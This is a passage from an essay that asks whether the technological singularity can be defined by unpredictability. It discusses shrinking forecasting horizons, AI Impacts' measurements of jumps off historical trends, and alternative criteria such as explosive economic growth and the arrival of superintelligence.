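Something similar could have happened on a small scale in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. Missiles like it cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace explains why the jump had to be large. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to coast the whole way. If one ignores the air and the curve of the Earth, a missile that travels a distance *R* after a launch at 45 degrees moves over the ground at a speed of

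√(*gR* ÷ 2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 1,600 miles or so across the Atlantic, this comes to about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of any aircraft of the day. A missile that could cross the ocean at all would therefore break the record by a huge margin. Someone who had watched rockets steadily improving could have predicted this before it happened.

### Three ways to repair the test

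Unpredictability could be measured by how much better forecasters do than a simple baseline such as "no change". A sensible threshold for a break would be the loss of that advantage for several years in a row, which would exclude short disruptions.

Faster progress alone does not satisfy this version. When a technology speeds up, a forecaster's errors grow, but so do the errors of someone who predicts no change, so the forecaster's skill relative to that baseline can stay the same.

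The skill test has a weakness, because forecasters also lose their skill when progress stops. Someone who still expects rapid improvement will then do far worse than someone who predicts no change. In 1993, Vinge described a future in which computers stop getting better because nobody can automate their design. The first few years of that future would look like a singularity by the skill test, although Vinge thought it would be the end of progress and that people would probably see it as a golden age.

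One could say instead that a singularity is approaching when the prediction horizon shrinks towards zero. Vinge noticed something like this in his own work, according to *Deep Dive*, a post about his 1993 essay. In the 1960s he could easily find story ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture, but by the early 1990s the delay seemed to be about eighteen months.

However, steady acceleration is enough to shrink the horizon. Suppose that a forecaster is reliable for the next *c* doublings of performance, however long they take, and that performance doubles *r* times a year. Then

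horizon in years = *c* ÷ *r*

If the forecasting horizon is *c* doubling times and *c* is 4, then a technology that speeds up from one doubling every ten years to one every year cuts the horizon from 40 years to four, even though the forecaster is as good as before. If the technology keeps speeding up without limit, the horizon shrinks toward zero, but no single year marks a break.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, *t*ₛ. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so four doublings take fifteen-sixteenths of it. A forecaster who can predict four doublings ahead therefore has a horizon of about 94 years when a century remains, and about eleven months when one year remains. The horizon shrinks to zero at *t*ₛ even if the forecaster has been right about every doubling.

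Kelly also pointed out that an exponential curve on an ordinary chart seems to shoot upwards just before the present, whichever year one draws it. Someone who drew it in 1800 would have thought the singularity was about to happen. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that he had meant a point past which it is difficult, though not impossible, to see, rather than a point of infinity. That answers the objection about infinity, but a definition based on difficulty still has to specify how difficult prediction must be, just as one based on unpredictability has to specify how unpredictable events must be.

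A short forecasting horizon can still matter a great deal. If forecasts of electricity demand fail after three years, a government cannot safely plan a power station that takes ten years to build. The horizon is therefore worth measuring, but a drop below three years does not by itself mark a break in history.

Measuring the forecasting horizon in doublings instead of years removes the effect of speed. In the example above, the horizon would stay at four doublings throughout. If it fell to two and then to one, the technology really would be getting harder to predict.

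Even a horizon that shrinks when measured in doublings could occur without a singularity, because technologies that improve quickly also tend to improve erratically. In the earlier calculation from Farmer and Lafond's data, the slower technology's cost fell about ninefold within its horizon and the faster one's about threefold. By the same formula, a technology whose cost fell by 63 per cent a year would have a horizon of about eight months, in which its cost would only halve. A shrinking horizon would therefore be a sign of something new only if it shrank more than expected from faster progress alone.

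Testing for such a break would require forecasts of the same quantities, with stated ranges, made at regular intervals over decades. The forecasts would have to begin before the speed-up to provide a baseline. They would also need a common unit of progress, and it is hard to see what unit would cover both a cheaper chip and a new vaccine.

Detecting a change in predictability also takes many forecasts. Suppose that forecasters used to come within a factor of two of the truth 70 per cent of the time, and now do so 50 per cent of the time. To have a good chance of detecting that fall, one would need about 90 independent forecasts from each period. The 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data give at most 53 separate ten-year forecasts per decade, and these are not fully independent, since one war or recession can affect many prices at once. But shorter horizons would make the test quicker,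 because six-month forecasts can be checked after six months.

### Jumps off the trend

Researchers can also look for breaks without using anyone's forecasts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group was still updating in 2020, measures how many years early a new result came:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

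For example, suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years' progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers decide whether each trend is linear or exponential and take the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch they consider relevant. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's expected progress comes at once, AI Impacts (2019) does not count it as a discontinuity, because the measure has only caught up with its trend.

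The group examined 38 trends and found 63 events that had produced 88 jumps, each worth more than ten years of progress. Many of these trends were so noisy or patchy that a jump meant little, so the researchers judged which jumps were clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced such a jump worth at least a century of progress.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
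| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
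| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words. The cable may have been no progress for long messages. It also failed after about a month.

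The jumps also depend on the choice of curve. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. But the size of British warships had been following something like a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the warships show no jumps, and the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13. Grace calls this an apparently impending "ship size singularity". The trend did not continue, and it seems to have taken about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

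A large jump is therefore weak evidence of a lasting break. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. But jumps often come with a change of pace. In 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. After 1987, for instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

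Some famous advances produced no sudden jump in progress. Penicillin did not make deaths from syphilis in the United States fall unusually fast. The best chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, even though they overtook the best human players during that time, so machines can surpass people at something without a break in the trend.

The ten events came from trends that people had suggested because they looked discontinuous, so the share of trends with a large, clear jump (12 of 38) probably overstates how common such jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate check of 50 technologies, 12 of which had big discontinuities. Its writer guessed that a stricter investigation would confirm about four of those, and thought even four might be too many.

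AI Impacts in effect measures how unpredictable a development would be to someone who only extends past trends. This largely removes the disagreement between insiders and outsiders, because anyone who uses the same data and curve gets the same answer. But the method detects departures from a trend whether or not they surprised anyone, so the missile of 1957 would have the same score even if every newspaper had predicted it.

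### What unpredictability adds to the alternatives

A jump in the world's growth rate is a better criterion for most purposes. Davidson defines "explosive" growth as more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about 15 in Hanson's industrial mode. None of the ten events in the table produced growth close to that rate.

People might also notice such a jump as it happened. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson estimated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal. A sharper transition would leave less time. But the criterion would miss a singularity that changed who held power without making the economy grow faster.

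The arrival of superintelligence is a more direct criterion, because people can compare machines with humans without forecasting anything. Observers would still have to agree on which tests cover nearly all intellectual work. The arrival might also look more sudden than it was. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence improves at a constant rate, but people hardly notice differences between minds far below their own. The machines seem stupid for years, then appear to leap ahead as they pass through the narrow human range, which may surprise everyone even though progress has not sped up.

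Rapid economic growth and superintelligence could each occur without the other. Hanson thinks computer copies of human brains could make output double within weeks even if they were no smarter than humans, because companies could make new workers so cheaply. A superintelligence might have no effect on growth if its owners kept it isolated.

Unpredictability could help single out one future moment, when the last human insiders are gone. The historical objection does not apply to this version, which offers the kind of difference Vinge wanted when he rejected the word "horizon" in 1998. But people could look for that moment without scoring any forecasts, by checking whether machines were doing all the inventing. The change might also be gradual, since the machines' share of inventions could rise over many years.

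Unpredictability is more useful as a testable claim about the singularity than as part of its definition. If people identify the arrival of superintelligence in some other way, they can test the event horizon thesis by checking whether the distance ahead they can predict, measured in progress, shrinks by more than the technology's speed and volatility would explain.
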